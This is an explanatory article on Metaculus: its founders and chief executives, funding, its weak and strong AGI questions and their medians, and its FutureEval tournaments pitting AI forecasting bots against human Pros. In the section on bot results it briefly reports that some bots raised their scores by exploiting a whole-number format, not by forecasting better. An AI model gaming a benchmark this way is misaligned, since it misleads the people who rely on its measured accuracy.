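# Metaculus: its founders, chief executives and work on AI forecasting

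## Who has led Metaculus, and how it is constituted and funded

Metaculus is a website where people and AI programs give probabilities for future events and earn scores for their accuracy. Two physicists and a data scientist from Santa Cruz, California, opened it to the public at the end of 2015. By September 2022 it held more than a million forecasts, on subjects from epidemics to spaceflight. Many people who work on AI know it for its forecasts of when AI will reach broad, roughly human-level ability, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The company that runs the site is legally a business, but its charter commits it to serving the public. One philanthropic funder has supplied most of the grant money on record.

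### How the site works

Each Metaculus question has resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling it. Staff write many of the questions. Any registered user can propose others, and moderators pick the best and edit them. The criteria have to be precise enough that readers would agree, before and after the event, on whether it had happened. In its FAQ, Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" for this reason and prefers a question about the country's score in a particular report on political freedom in 2050. Some questions have yes-or-no answers, while others call for a number or a date, for which the forecaster gives a full probability distribution. In a conditional pair, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if a second event happens and if it does not.

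Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, and they go by its resolution criteria, not the accompanying background text. Even when the criteria are clear, there may not be enough evidence to settle the question. One question was whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. They probably did, but nobody could show it, so the administrators resolved it as Ambiguous and scored no one. For questions that might rank in the top 1% for impact, Metaculus names a person or panel in advance to decide the resolution.

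Forecasters can revise their forecasts until a question closes, and the site combines them into the Community Prediction. By default this is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It uses only each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and weights the nth in proportion to e^√n. On a question with N forecasters, roughly √N new or updated forecasts are enough to shift the figure substantially. With 100 forecasters, the newest dozen carry about half the total weight. The Community Prediction can therefore change quickly when news breaks, but a single outlying forecast barely moves it. A forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it or has changed that setting. The site hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. By default, the figure also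 excludes bots, which are AI programs that research questions and submit forecasts without human help on each one.

Metaculus used to calculate a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good track records. In the Federation of American Scientists interview *Prepping for the Climate Tipping Points Tournament with Metaculus' Gaia Dempsey*, Dempsey, then chief executive, praised this kind of weighting as a way to control for cognitive biases across a population of forecasters. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Metaculus retired the figure in November 2024.

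Once the outcome is known, each forecaster gets a Baseline score, which compares the forecast with an impartial baseline, and a Peer score, which compares it with everyone else's. The FAQ works through a case in which three people forecast over five days and the event then happens:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | +96 |
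| Bailey | 60% | 60% | 60% | – | – | +10 |
| Cedar | – | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | −106 |
| Community Prediction | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | |

The Peer scores sum to zero because one person's gain is the others' loss. Alex never changes the forecast, but earns 6 points on the first day, when the only rival is Bailey at 60%, and 28 points on each of the last two days, when the only rival is Cedar at 20%. Bailey withdraws after day three and earns nothing from then on. Metaculus aims for "proper" scoring, under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really believe.

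Metaculus differs from prediction markets in that forecasters don't stake money. In a market, traders buy and sell shares with real or virtual currency, and the price serves as the probability, so a trader who feels sure can push it further by buying more shares. On Metaculus, a forecaster states a probability, which gets no extra weight from the forecaster's conviction or wealth. Tournaments do pay cash prizes, which Metaculus divides according to accuracy and the amount of forecasting each entrant did. The Metaculus Cup for autumn 2026, for example, has a pool of $5,000.

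Metaculus hires Pro Forecasters for some projects that call for a smaller group than the crowd. It ranks candidates by a weighted mix of their accuracy and comment rankings, with the Peer score counting most. Candidates need at least 75 resolved questions across several subjects, at least a year of experience, and a habit of explaining their forecasts clearly, because paying clients also want the reasoning. Metaculus will consider people who built their records elsewhere.

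### The founders

Anthony Aguirre is a theoretical physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who works on cosmology and the foundations of quantum mechanics. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds speculative physics. Metaculus grew out of both. Aguirre told the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who blogs as Bee (2016), that the first motive was to forecast how technologies such as AI and genetic engineering would unfold. The Future of Life Institute could have hired researchers to do this, but he wanted to see whether a large group of volunteers could do it. The second motive was to judge research before anyone paid for it. Aguirre had in mind choices ranging from which of 40 papers to read to whether to fund a $2 million experiment.

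Aguirre (2016) explained the reasoning behind the first aim in *Predicting the Future (of Life)*. He criticized experts who call a catastrophe unlikely but will not say whether they mean 1% or 0.0001%, because nobody can then decide how much effort to put into preventing it. Small probabilities are hard to judge directly, so he proposed breaking unlikely events into steps. A path to nuclear war might run from protests by ethnic Russians in Estonia, through a NATO build-up and deaths among the demonstrators, to armed conflict, and forecasters could estimate the probability of each step. Enough such chains would make a "probability map" of part of the future. The site's name adapts that of the Mentaculus, a fictional probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

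Aguirre has since been unenthusiastic about how the first plan turned out. Asked how useful Metaculus had been to the Future of Life Institute, he told Filan (2025), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, "Surprisingly little". He said that whether a well-defined event is 70% or 80% likely hardly ever changes a decision. He had found value in turning vague worries into questions with checkable answers. He allowed some exceptions, such as the war in Ukraine, to which Metaculus gave a higher probability than most people did. He thought a few people had left the country because of the forecast. His assessment carries weight because he had the most reason to say the opposite, but it concerns the site's use to one organisation and is little evidence of its accuracy.

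Greg Laughlin, an astrophysicist, was a colleague of Aguirre's at Santa Cruz. According to the FAQ, his expertise in prediction ranges from the milliseconds that matter in high-frequency trading to the long-term stability of the solar system. AAVSO's *Scientific prediction markets* (2015), a 30 December notice to an association of variable-star observers, introduced Metaculus as his new citizen-science project and mentioned that he had earlier helped to run searches for planets around other stars with the association's members. Laughlin later became a professor of astronomy at Yale. In *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, Laughlin (2020) argued for crowd forecasting in epidemiology.

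Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*, published in 2016 when the site had about 1,300 registered users, listed a third creator, the former Santa Cruz postdoc Max Wainwright. Many accounts, including the FAQ, name only Aguirre and Laughlin. The Org's *Carroll Wainwright*, a career profile evidently of the same person, lists Wainwright as chief technology officer from September 2014 to August 2021, but not as chief executive. For two of those years Wainwright was also a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil-society groups together. Wainwright joined OpenAI in September 2021. LLMpeople's *Carroll Wainwright*, an entry in a directory of AI researchers, now describes Wainwright as a former OpenAI employee and an AI advisor at Metaculus.

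Aguirre's and Wainwright's biographies date the start of Metaculus to 2014, while the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives November 2015. The founders most likely began work in 2014 and opened the site late the next year.

### Dempsey and Turan

Metaculus announced Gaia Dempsey's appointment as chief executive during the pandemic, probably in August or September 2020, judging by the announcement's place in the site's numbering. The announcement, which gives Aguirre's account of the change, mentions no previous chief executive. Dempsey had by then spent more than a year with Metaculus, first as an adviser and then as the person most responsible for its pandemic forecasting. Aguirre remained president of the board and said the founders would stay closely involved.

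Under Dempsey, Metaculus grew from a volunteer-minded project into an organisation with departments. In spring 2022 it adopted a new mission, to build "epistemic infrastructure", which Dempsey used to mean shared tools for working out what is true and what is likely to happen. Dempsey compared the site to a neural network, with independent forecasts as the input, scores and prizes as the reward, and individual errors tending to cancel out. The FAQ acknowledges that errors cancel only if the crowd does not share the same bias.

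The war in Ukraine was the plan's first large test. Metaculus opened a tournament on the conflict within 48 hours of the invasion. In her letter on 2022, Dempsey reported recruiting more than 30 Pro Forecasters in response to the war and setting up a review for forecasts that might be dangerous to publish. Some of these forecasters then worked on a report about the risk that Russia would use nuclear weapons. Metaculus also launched 13 tournaments that year, with a total of $77,500 in prizes, and doubled its headcount.

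AI became one of Metaculus's four priorities, alongside biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change. In September 2022 Metaculus announced an AI forecasting team led by Lawrence Phillips, until then its senior machine learning engineer, and advertised for two analysts and another engineer. It told applicants that the team would keep the site's AI data organized, build models that could forecast a very large number of questions, and share the results with researchers and decision-makers. Around that time, Metaculus was also recruiting a chief of staff and a new chief technology officer. A later chief technology officer, who writes online as dschwarz, now runs the forecasting company FutureSearch.

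Deger Turan succeeded Dempsey in April 2024. He had been the first president and chief executive of the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit, where, according to FAS's *Vehbi Deger Turan*, he developed Talk to the City, a platform that helps under-resourced communities be heard by the officials who serve them. Before that he founded Cerebra Technologies, which forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand for governments, hedge funds and retailers. Turan's earlier work involved drawing usable conclusions from what large numbers of people think, which is close to what Metaculus does.

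His first large decision was to publish the site's code. Turan (2024) explained in June that he had wondered before joining why Metaculus had not already done so. Colleagues had discussed it but worried about security, about outsiders struggling to follow the code, and about forecasters exploiting flaws in the scoring. After watching a new scoring system run for some time without trouble, he judged the risk acceptable. With the code public, outsiders can check how the site combines and scores forecasts, and other groups can build their own forecasting systems. A developer at QURI, which makes open-source forecasting tools, welcomed the plan in a reply but doubted that many people would reuse such a large, tightly connected program as a whole.

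Metaculus rewrote the site's code before releasing it later in 2024 under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially. Chevalier, who works for Metaculus, said the rewrite was also meant to make experiments quicker. His account of what needed fixing is similar to Aguirre's. He wrote that newcomers do not know what to do with a forecast of 75%, and that an accurate answer is useless if it would change nobody's mind. Among other remedies, he proposed having forecasters and decision-makers write questions together, and asking forecasters for their reasons in a structured form as well as their numbers.

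Turan was still chief executive in 2026, according to Lawfare's *Deger Turan*. Aguirre keeps the title of president of Metaculus and is also a professor and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, according to *Anthony Aguirre*, a biography from the technology policy centre Silicon Flatirons.

### Legal form and money

On 12 September 2022 Metaculus announced that it had become a public benefit corporation. Its charter now commits it to helping the communities of forecasters and forecasting researchers grow and learn, informing the decisions of people who serve the public good, and giving the public more access to forecasts that matter to them. Dempsey said the company would report on these commitments every year.

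Unlike a charity, a company of this kind has shareholders, may pay them dividends and gets no tax exemption. It differs from an ordinary company in its directors' duties. State laws vary, but under Delaware's, the best-known model, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the benefits named in its charter. The law does not specify how much profit they should forgo, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over a neglected benefit. Delaware requires a report only every two years, and only to shareholders, so an annual public report would go well beyond the minimum. Metaculus's commitments are broad and set no quantities or deadlines, so it would be hard to prove that the company had broken one.

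Dempsey's letter on 2022 covers much of what an annual report would, including the new tournaments, the research papers and the work with public health agencies. But she presented it as a year in review, arranged it by activity, and did not assess the company against each of its commitments. The site still described its owner as a public benefit corporation in September 2026.

The largest known sums have come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $5.5 million in core funding in the summer of 2022, which Dempsey spent on the expansion. By that August its grants to Metaculus totalled $5.6 million, by the EA Forum's count, and Effective Altruism Funds, a smaller grant-maker in the same movement, had given more than $300,000. Further support followed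 in April 2023. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave another $2.75 million to improve the platform, hoping for more accurate forecasts on subjects relevant to its own work, including AI and pandemic preparedness. A $20,000 grant from the FTX Future Fund arrived in October 2022, weeks before the cryptocurrency exchange behind that fund went bankrupt.

Metaculus also earns fees by running tournaments for clients, hiring out its Pro Forecasters and selling private versions of the site, where an organisation can put questions to its own members. When Turan announced the release of the code, he said Metaculus might still keep some products for business customers proprietary, because he thought selling forecasts was one way to get people to use them.

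Depending on one large donor is a practical risk, because a company that doubles its staff on a grant has to replace the money when the grant ends. It may also influence which questions the site asks. Open Philanthropy pays for forecasts in the fields where it makes grants, and AI and biosecurity are priorities for Metaculus too, though Aguirre was interested in both before the grants. The donor does not choose the probabilities, and forecasters who adjusted theirs to please it would lose points when the questions resolved. The scoring discourages this well on a question that closes in three months, but less well on a question about AGI that may stay open for decades, where the forecast depends for a long time on who takes part.

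## How the questions on the arrival of AGI work

Metaculus runs two well-known questions on the arrival of AGI. Number 3479 is about the first "weakly general" AI system and number 5121 is about the first "general" one, so people often call them the weak and strong AGI questions. Each replaces the loose idea of AGI with a list of tests, so a forecast is an estimate of when the public will learn that a single system can pass all of them.

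### The weak AGI question

Aguirre wrote the weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, under his first name (Anthony, 2020). He opened it on 18 January 2020 and set it to close in 2200. Surveys of AI researchers gave dates many decades apart. The question's background text, as recorded in Metaculus (2023), cites one survey in which half the researchers gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. Aguirre hoped the site's forecasters could narrow that range.

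The system has to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the program from a person. The standard is that of the Silver Prize in the Loebner contest for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can pin down. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy.
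- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The system must work from images of the pages and have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training.
- Learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

One unified system has to pass all four tests. It should be able to explain its reasoning on a mathematics problem, for example, or describe its progress in the game, so a developer cannot bundle four specialist programs together. The developer can demonstrate the system or credibly state that it would pass. If people dispute the result, Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses settle it by majority vote.

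By March 2026, some observers thought the game was the only requirement still unmet. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported a tally shared by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. According to the tally, GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT.

That tally is generous. GPT-4.5 fooled most judges in tests that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. Nobody ever won the Loebner Silver Prize, and the contest last took place in 2019. GPT-3 scored about 78% on WinoGrande, the question's example of a suitable set of schemas, although later models have passed 90%. The SAT condition may be the most problematic. GPT-4's score was high enough, but developers train language models on much of the public web, which contains many SAT papers. Read literally, the limit of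 ten exams in the training data might disqualify every leading model.

Montezuma's Revenge is still the clearest obstacle. The game rewards the player only after long sequences of correct moves, so a program that learns by trial and error gets very little feedback. Specialist programs have explored the game thoroughly, but they needed far more than 100 hours of play and cannot discuss an SAT problem.

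### The strong AGI question

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, wrote the strong AGI question. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August and accepts forecasts until December 2199. Its tests are harder. At least some people must be able to pass each one, but a typical graduate might not. Again a single system has to do everything:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio. The test is adversarial, which means, in the wording copied into Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, that the judges have instructions to ask "interesting and difficult questions". Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money.
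- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The developer may supply suitable robotic hardware.
- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with one attempt at each.

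AI has already passed the MMLU average, with OpenAI's o1 model scoring about 92% in 2024. The 75% minimum for each subject is harder to meet than it looks because the exam itself contains errors. Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined in 2024, so a system that knew virology perfectly could still score below 75%. Few developers now publish APPS scores, because they have moved on to harder programming tests. Programming is unlikely to delay the question's resolution, since AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

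The model car and the long Turing test are harder requirements. Metaculus had not accepted any system as passing the full list by 6 December 2026, when its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open. A developer could film a robot assembling the model Ferrari or give a similar demonstration. The question can also resolve on a credible statement from the developer or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts.

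### Reading a forecast of a date

On a date question, the Community Prediction spreads probability over all possible dates, and Metaculus condenses it into three. In July 2026 Metaculus showed the weak AGI question at 3 September 2027, with 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 in brackets. These dates cut the probability into quarters:

| Period in which the weak AGI question resolves | Probability |
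|---|---|
| Before 23 September 2026 | 25% |
| 23 September 2026 to 3 September 2027 | 25% |
| 3 September 2027 to 1 November 2029 | 25% |
| After 1 November 2029, or never | 25% |

The middle date is the median, which is not the most likely date but the one by which the forecasters together thought the system was as likely as not to have appeared. The bracketed dates enclose half the probability, so the answer should fall outside them half the time even if the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The quarter of the probability just before the median spans about 11 months and the quarter just after it spans about 26 months, because there is a limit to how soon a breakthrough can come, but it may take very long. In August 2025, Metaculus showed 2.3% of the probability falling after 2200.

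### How the medians have moved

The largest shift was on the weak AGI question. Its median forecast came forward by about 25 years between early 2020 and 2023, a period that included the release of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, as reported in The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI, kept copies of the strong AGI question from early 2026.

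| Date of forecast | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
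| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

Over almost two years, the median forecast for the arrival of strong AGI moved from April 2030 to 2033 and back to April 2030. Because time had passed while the date ended up unchanged, the expected wait fell from about five years to a little over three.

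Part of the drift to later dates may only reflect the passing of time. In July 2025 Metaculus showed a quarter of the probability on the weak AGI question falling before 28 December 2025. That date passed with the question still open. A forecaster who had learned nothing else would have had to remove that quarter and scale up the rest, which would move the median of the old forecast to between May 2027 and May 2030. The median of June 2026 falls inside that range, so the later median need not mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI. The passing of time cannot explain the median's move to earlier dates over the summer of 2026, because waiting without a resolution can only push a median later.

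A relatively small group of forecasters can cause such a swing. About 1,800 people have forecast on the weak AGI question, but the site gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newest 60 or so carry about half the total weight.

Forecasters' stated reasons are a limited guide to their forecasts. Users can list "key factors" under a question and vote on them. In December 2026, the factors on the strong AGI question included funding, electricity supply, export controls on chips, regulation and a war over Taiwan. They also included a November post on the AI Futures Project's blog predicting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. The post is recent enough to have influenced the latest median. Some factors' labels appear to be reversed, as Metaculus showed a collapse in AI funding as hastening AGI and firm contracts for computing power as delaying it. On the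 weak AGI question in October 2025, a joke about an AI going to art school in Vienna had 22 votes, while a factor about AI agents working reliably over more than 50 steps had one.

### Disputes over the definitions

Some critics think a system could pass every test and still not deserve the name AGI. Traders in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of this at 76%. The market's creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might qualify. The figure is weak evidence, because few people traded and the creator will decide the outcome by personal judgement. The worry is still reasonable, and it applies with more force to the weak AGI question. Metaculus forecasters themselves expect further progress after weak AGI. In July 2026, their median estimate was that the first superintelligent system would follow 28 months later.

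The usual reply is that a public list of tests, even an imperfect one, gives people something they can check. By contrast, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the market research company Forrester declared that AGI had arrived because OpenAI's Astra model met the first of four stages in Forrester's own definition. That stage covers systems that work within a specific domain under close supervision. By that standard, AGI came about a year before the weak AGI median of July 2026 and more than three years before the strong one.

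The opposite complaint is that one odd test can keep a question from resolving long after AI has become general in any ordinary sense. A trader in Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it on these grounds, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. Developers gain little by spending 100 hours on an old Atari game. The provision for a developer's statement eases the problem, but somebody still has to make one. The forecasts therefore depend partly on what companies will choose to test and announce, and a median date can fall well after a capable system first exists.

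It is also unclear how many forecasters go by the criteria and how many go by the title alone. In December, the key factors on the strong AGI question dealt with money, chips, war and policy, and none mentioned the model car or the Turing test, which suggests that some forecasters go by the title. But the trader who bet on Montezuma's Revenge had clearly read the conditions.

The forecast date for AGI can shift by decades depending on how AGI is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful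 non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and doesn't need a robot.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming such agreement, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The median forecast for strong AGI on Metaculus that June was February 2033.

The definition explains only part of the gap, because different people answered the questions. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts see a 50% chance of AGI would be even later, probably in the 2050s. Comparing the two Metaculus questions is a better test of the definition's effect, because much the same people answer both. Their medians were more than three years apart in July 2026.

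### How accurate crowd forecasts are

Metaculus cannot score forecasts on either question until that question resolves, so the evidence on their accuracy is indirect. The median forecast for weak AGI has at different times been 18 October 2025 and January 2026, and both dates passed without a resolution. That alone does not discredit the forecasts, because they put half the probability on later dates. But those who expected weak AGI by 2025 were wrong about when the question would resolve.

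There is far more data on shorter-term questions. In October 2026 PNAS published a study of about a million resolved questions and market contracts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. According to the abstract quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the forecasts were well calibrated overall. Events given a 70% probability, for instance, happened about 70% of the time. The finding held across platforms and for horizons from hours to years. *The knowability of the future*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, reported that calibration was good even early on, when information was scarce.

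Calibration is only part of accuracy. A forecaster who gives every candidate in a ten-way race a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't show who is more likely to win. The averages also hide errors in particular fields. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *A Tel Aviv University Study*, reported that the platforms' probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. If the bias on technology extends to AGI, the Metaculus medians are too early. But results from questions that have already resolved are weak evidence about one that may stay open for decades.

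Metaculus analysed its own record after critics said its forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were "near chance". It found that the forecasts clearly beat naive baselines, and replied that the criticism relied on a small subset of the questions. Metaculus has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and naive baselines are easy to beat.

Other groups' forecasts suggest the opposite error. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and Todd had also underestimated it.

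In April and May 2026, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

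Asking experts instead of practised forecasters may not produce more accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that both groups made in 2022 on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and found them about equally accurate.

Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves and still expect a particular technological event too soon, because the event also depends on somebody building, testing and announcing the right thing. In the weak AGI question, AI quickly mastered most of the subject matter, but the Atari game and the limit on SAT papers have kept the question open.

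## How Metaculus tests AI forecasters against people

Metaculus can find out within months how well AI forecasts ordinary events, while its AGI questions may stay open for years. Its first test, the AI Forecasting Benchmark, began on 8 July 2024. The tournament had more than 300 yes-or-no questions, $30,000 in prizes and ten Pros as the human standard. At first the Pros were clearly better than the bots, but by 2026 a team of the best bots was so close to them that the results could not show which was better.

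The tournaments only use questions about events that have not happened yet. Researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved, which is quicker, but the answers may be in a model's training data or in misdated search results it retrieves. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus' synthesis of 11 of its own analyses, gives this problem as a reason to doubt several claims that AI matches the best human forecasters.

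### The three parts of FutureEval

In February 2026 Metaculus renamed the programme FutureEval. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes three parts:

- The model leaderboard ranks major AI models. Metaculus runs each one with a fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions and scores it as they resolve.
- In the bot tournaments, developers enter their own bots for a share of $175,000 a year. The main tournament offers $50,000 every four months, and a smaller one, MiniBench, offers $1,000 every two weeks.
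- The human baselines are forecasts by the Metaculus community and the Pros.

Metaculus also enters its own bots in the tournaments, more than 60 of them in spring 2026. They share a prompt of about 30 lines and differ mainly in the model they use. A typical bot searches the news, runs the prompt five times and submits a combined forecast. Metaculus uses the prompt to ask the model how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each answer might come about, and to tell it that the world usually changes slowly. Because the prompt is the same, differences in score are mostly due to the models.

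### A tournament step by step

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, set out how Metaculus ran the spring 2026 tournament:

1. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes. The 173 bots had to answer within that time. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus asked 327 questions and annulled 30, which left 297 to score.
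2. Ten Pros forecast on a largely random sample of 100 of these questions. They had three days for each, could see one another's forecasts and could discuss them. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts. One question proved ambiguous, so the two sides had 99 in common.
3. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the Pros had not received, and the top ten became the bot team. A bot therefore could not get onto the team through good luck on the shared questions. The rule also kept out a bot called cassi, which turned out to be the fourth-best bot on those questions.
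4. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts. It used the median for yes-or-no questions, an adjusted median for multiple-choice questions and an average of the distributions for numerical ones.
5. It compared the two combined forecasts on the 99 shared questions.

### The head-to-head score

The comparison uses a "spot" score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as one that counts only the forecast standing at a particular moment. In these tournaments that moment is when the question closes. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

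100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are those the teams gave to what actually happened. Zero means that they gave it the same probability, and a negative score means that the Pros gave it more.

If the bots put an event at 60% and the Pros put it at 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about −29, when the event happens. When it does not happen, the bots score 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about +69, because they gave the actual outcome 40% and the Pros gave it 20%. Over many such questions, the Pros outperform the bots only if more than about 71% of the events happen.

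### Results since 2024

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The score's interval was calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. There was no comparison with Pros for autumn 2025.

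On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to luck.

New question formats account for part of the apparent decline in early 2025. The first tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice ones in Q1 2025. In Q2 the bots scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numerical ones and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones. By spring 2026 the bots were slightly ahead on numerical questions, at +3.47, though there were only 27 of these. Some bot makers had also found a way to raise their scores without forecasting better. When the answer had to be a whole number, their bots put no probability on fractional values, which people could not easily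 do by clicking on a chart. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that removes this advantage.

Neither 2026 result is statistically significant. Gaps of this size could easily arise by chance between two equally good teams, but they could also arise if one team were better. The spring interval runs from a Pro lead of almost five points to a bot lead of more than two. To show that the teams were equal, Metaculus would have to decide in advance what gap was too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If future questions varied as much as spring's, Metaculus would need about 800 of them for a gap of 1.25 points to exceed the margin of error.

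The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it is no stronger evidence that AI forecasters and people are equally accurate. Wilson found that the change between the two seasons could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The same pattern would appear in the earlier example, if the bots gave events a 60% chance and the Pros gave them 80%. If those events happened 70% of the time, the Pros would do better on seven questions in ten, but the average score would be close to zero.

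### Why individual Pros could still lead

When Metaculus ranked forecasters individually on the spring questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and two bots beat the tenth. In summer, Pros took the top four places, and the best bot outscored the other six Pros.

Combining forecasts helps the bots more than it helps the Pros. Each bot works alone, so it makes some mistakes that the others don't, and taking the median removes them. The Pros have already seen one another's forecasts, so their individual forecasts already have some of the benefit of being combined. In spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

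The ranking also rewards answering more questions, because it adds up points over all of them. In spring, Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came fifteenth. Its average of 23.16 points per question would have put it fifth, among the Pros, though that average might have fallen if it had answered the rest.

### What made the bots better

At first, the choice of model mattered most. A house bot running OpenAI's o1 with only the standard prompt won the bot tournament in Q1 2025, and one running o3 came second out of 96 in Q2. The best house bot with the standard setup placed 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covered the autumn tournament, attributed the change to scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its searches, repeated forecasts and final answer. Once nearly everyone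 was using a leading model, differences in scaffolding mattered more.

GreeneiBot2 won in spring. Its maker says its scaffolding does several kinds of research in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, checks forecasts against the site's rules and combines the results of several runs.

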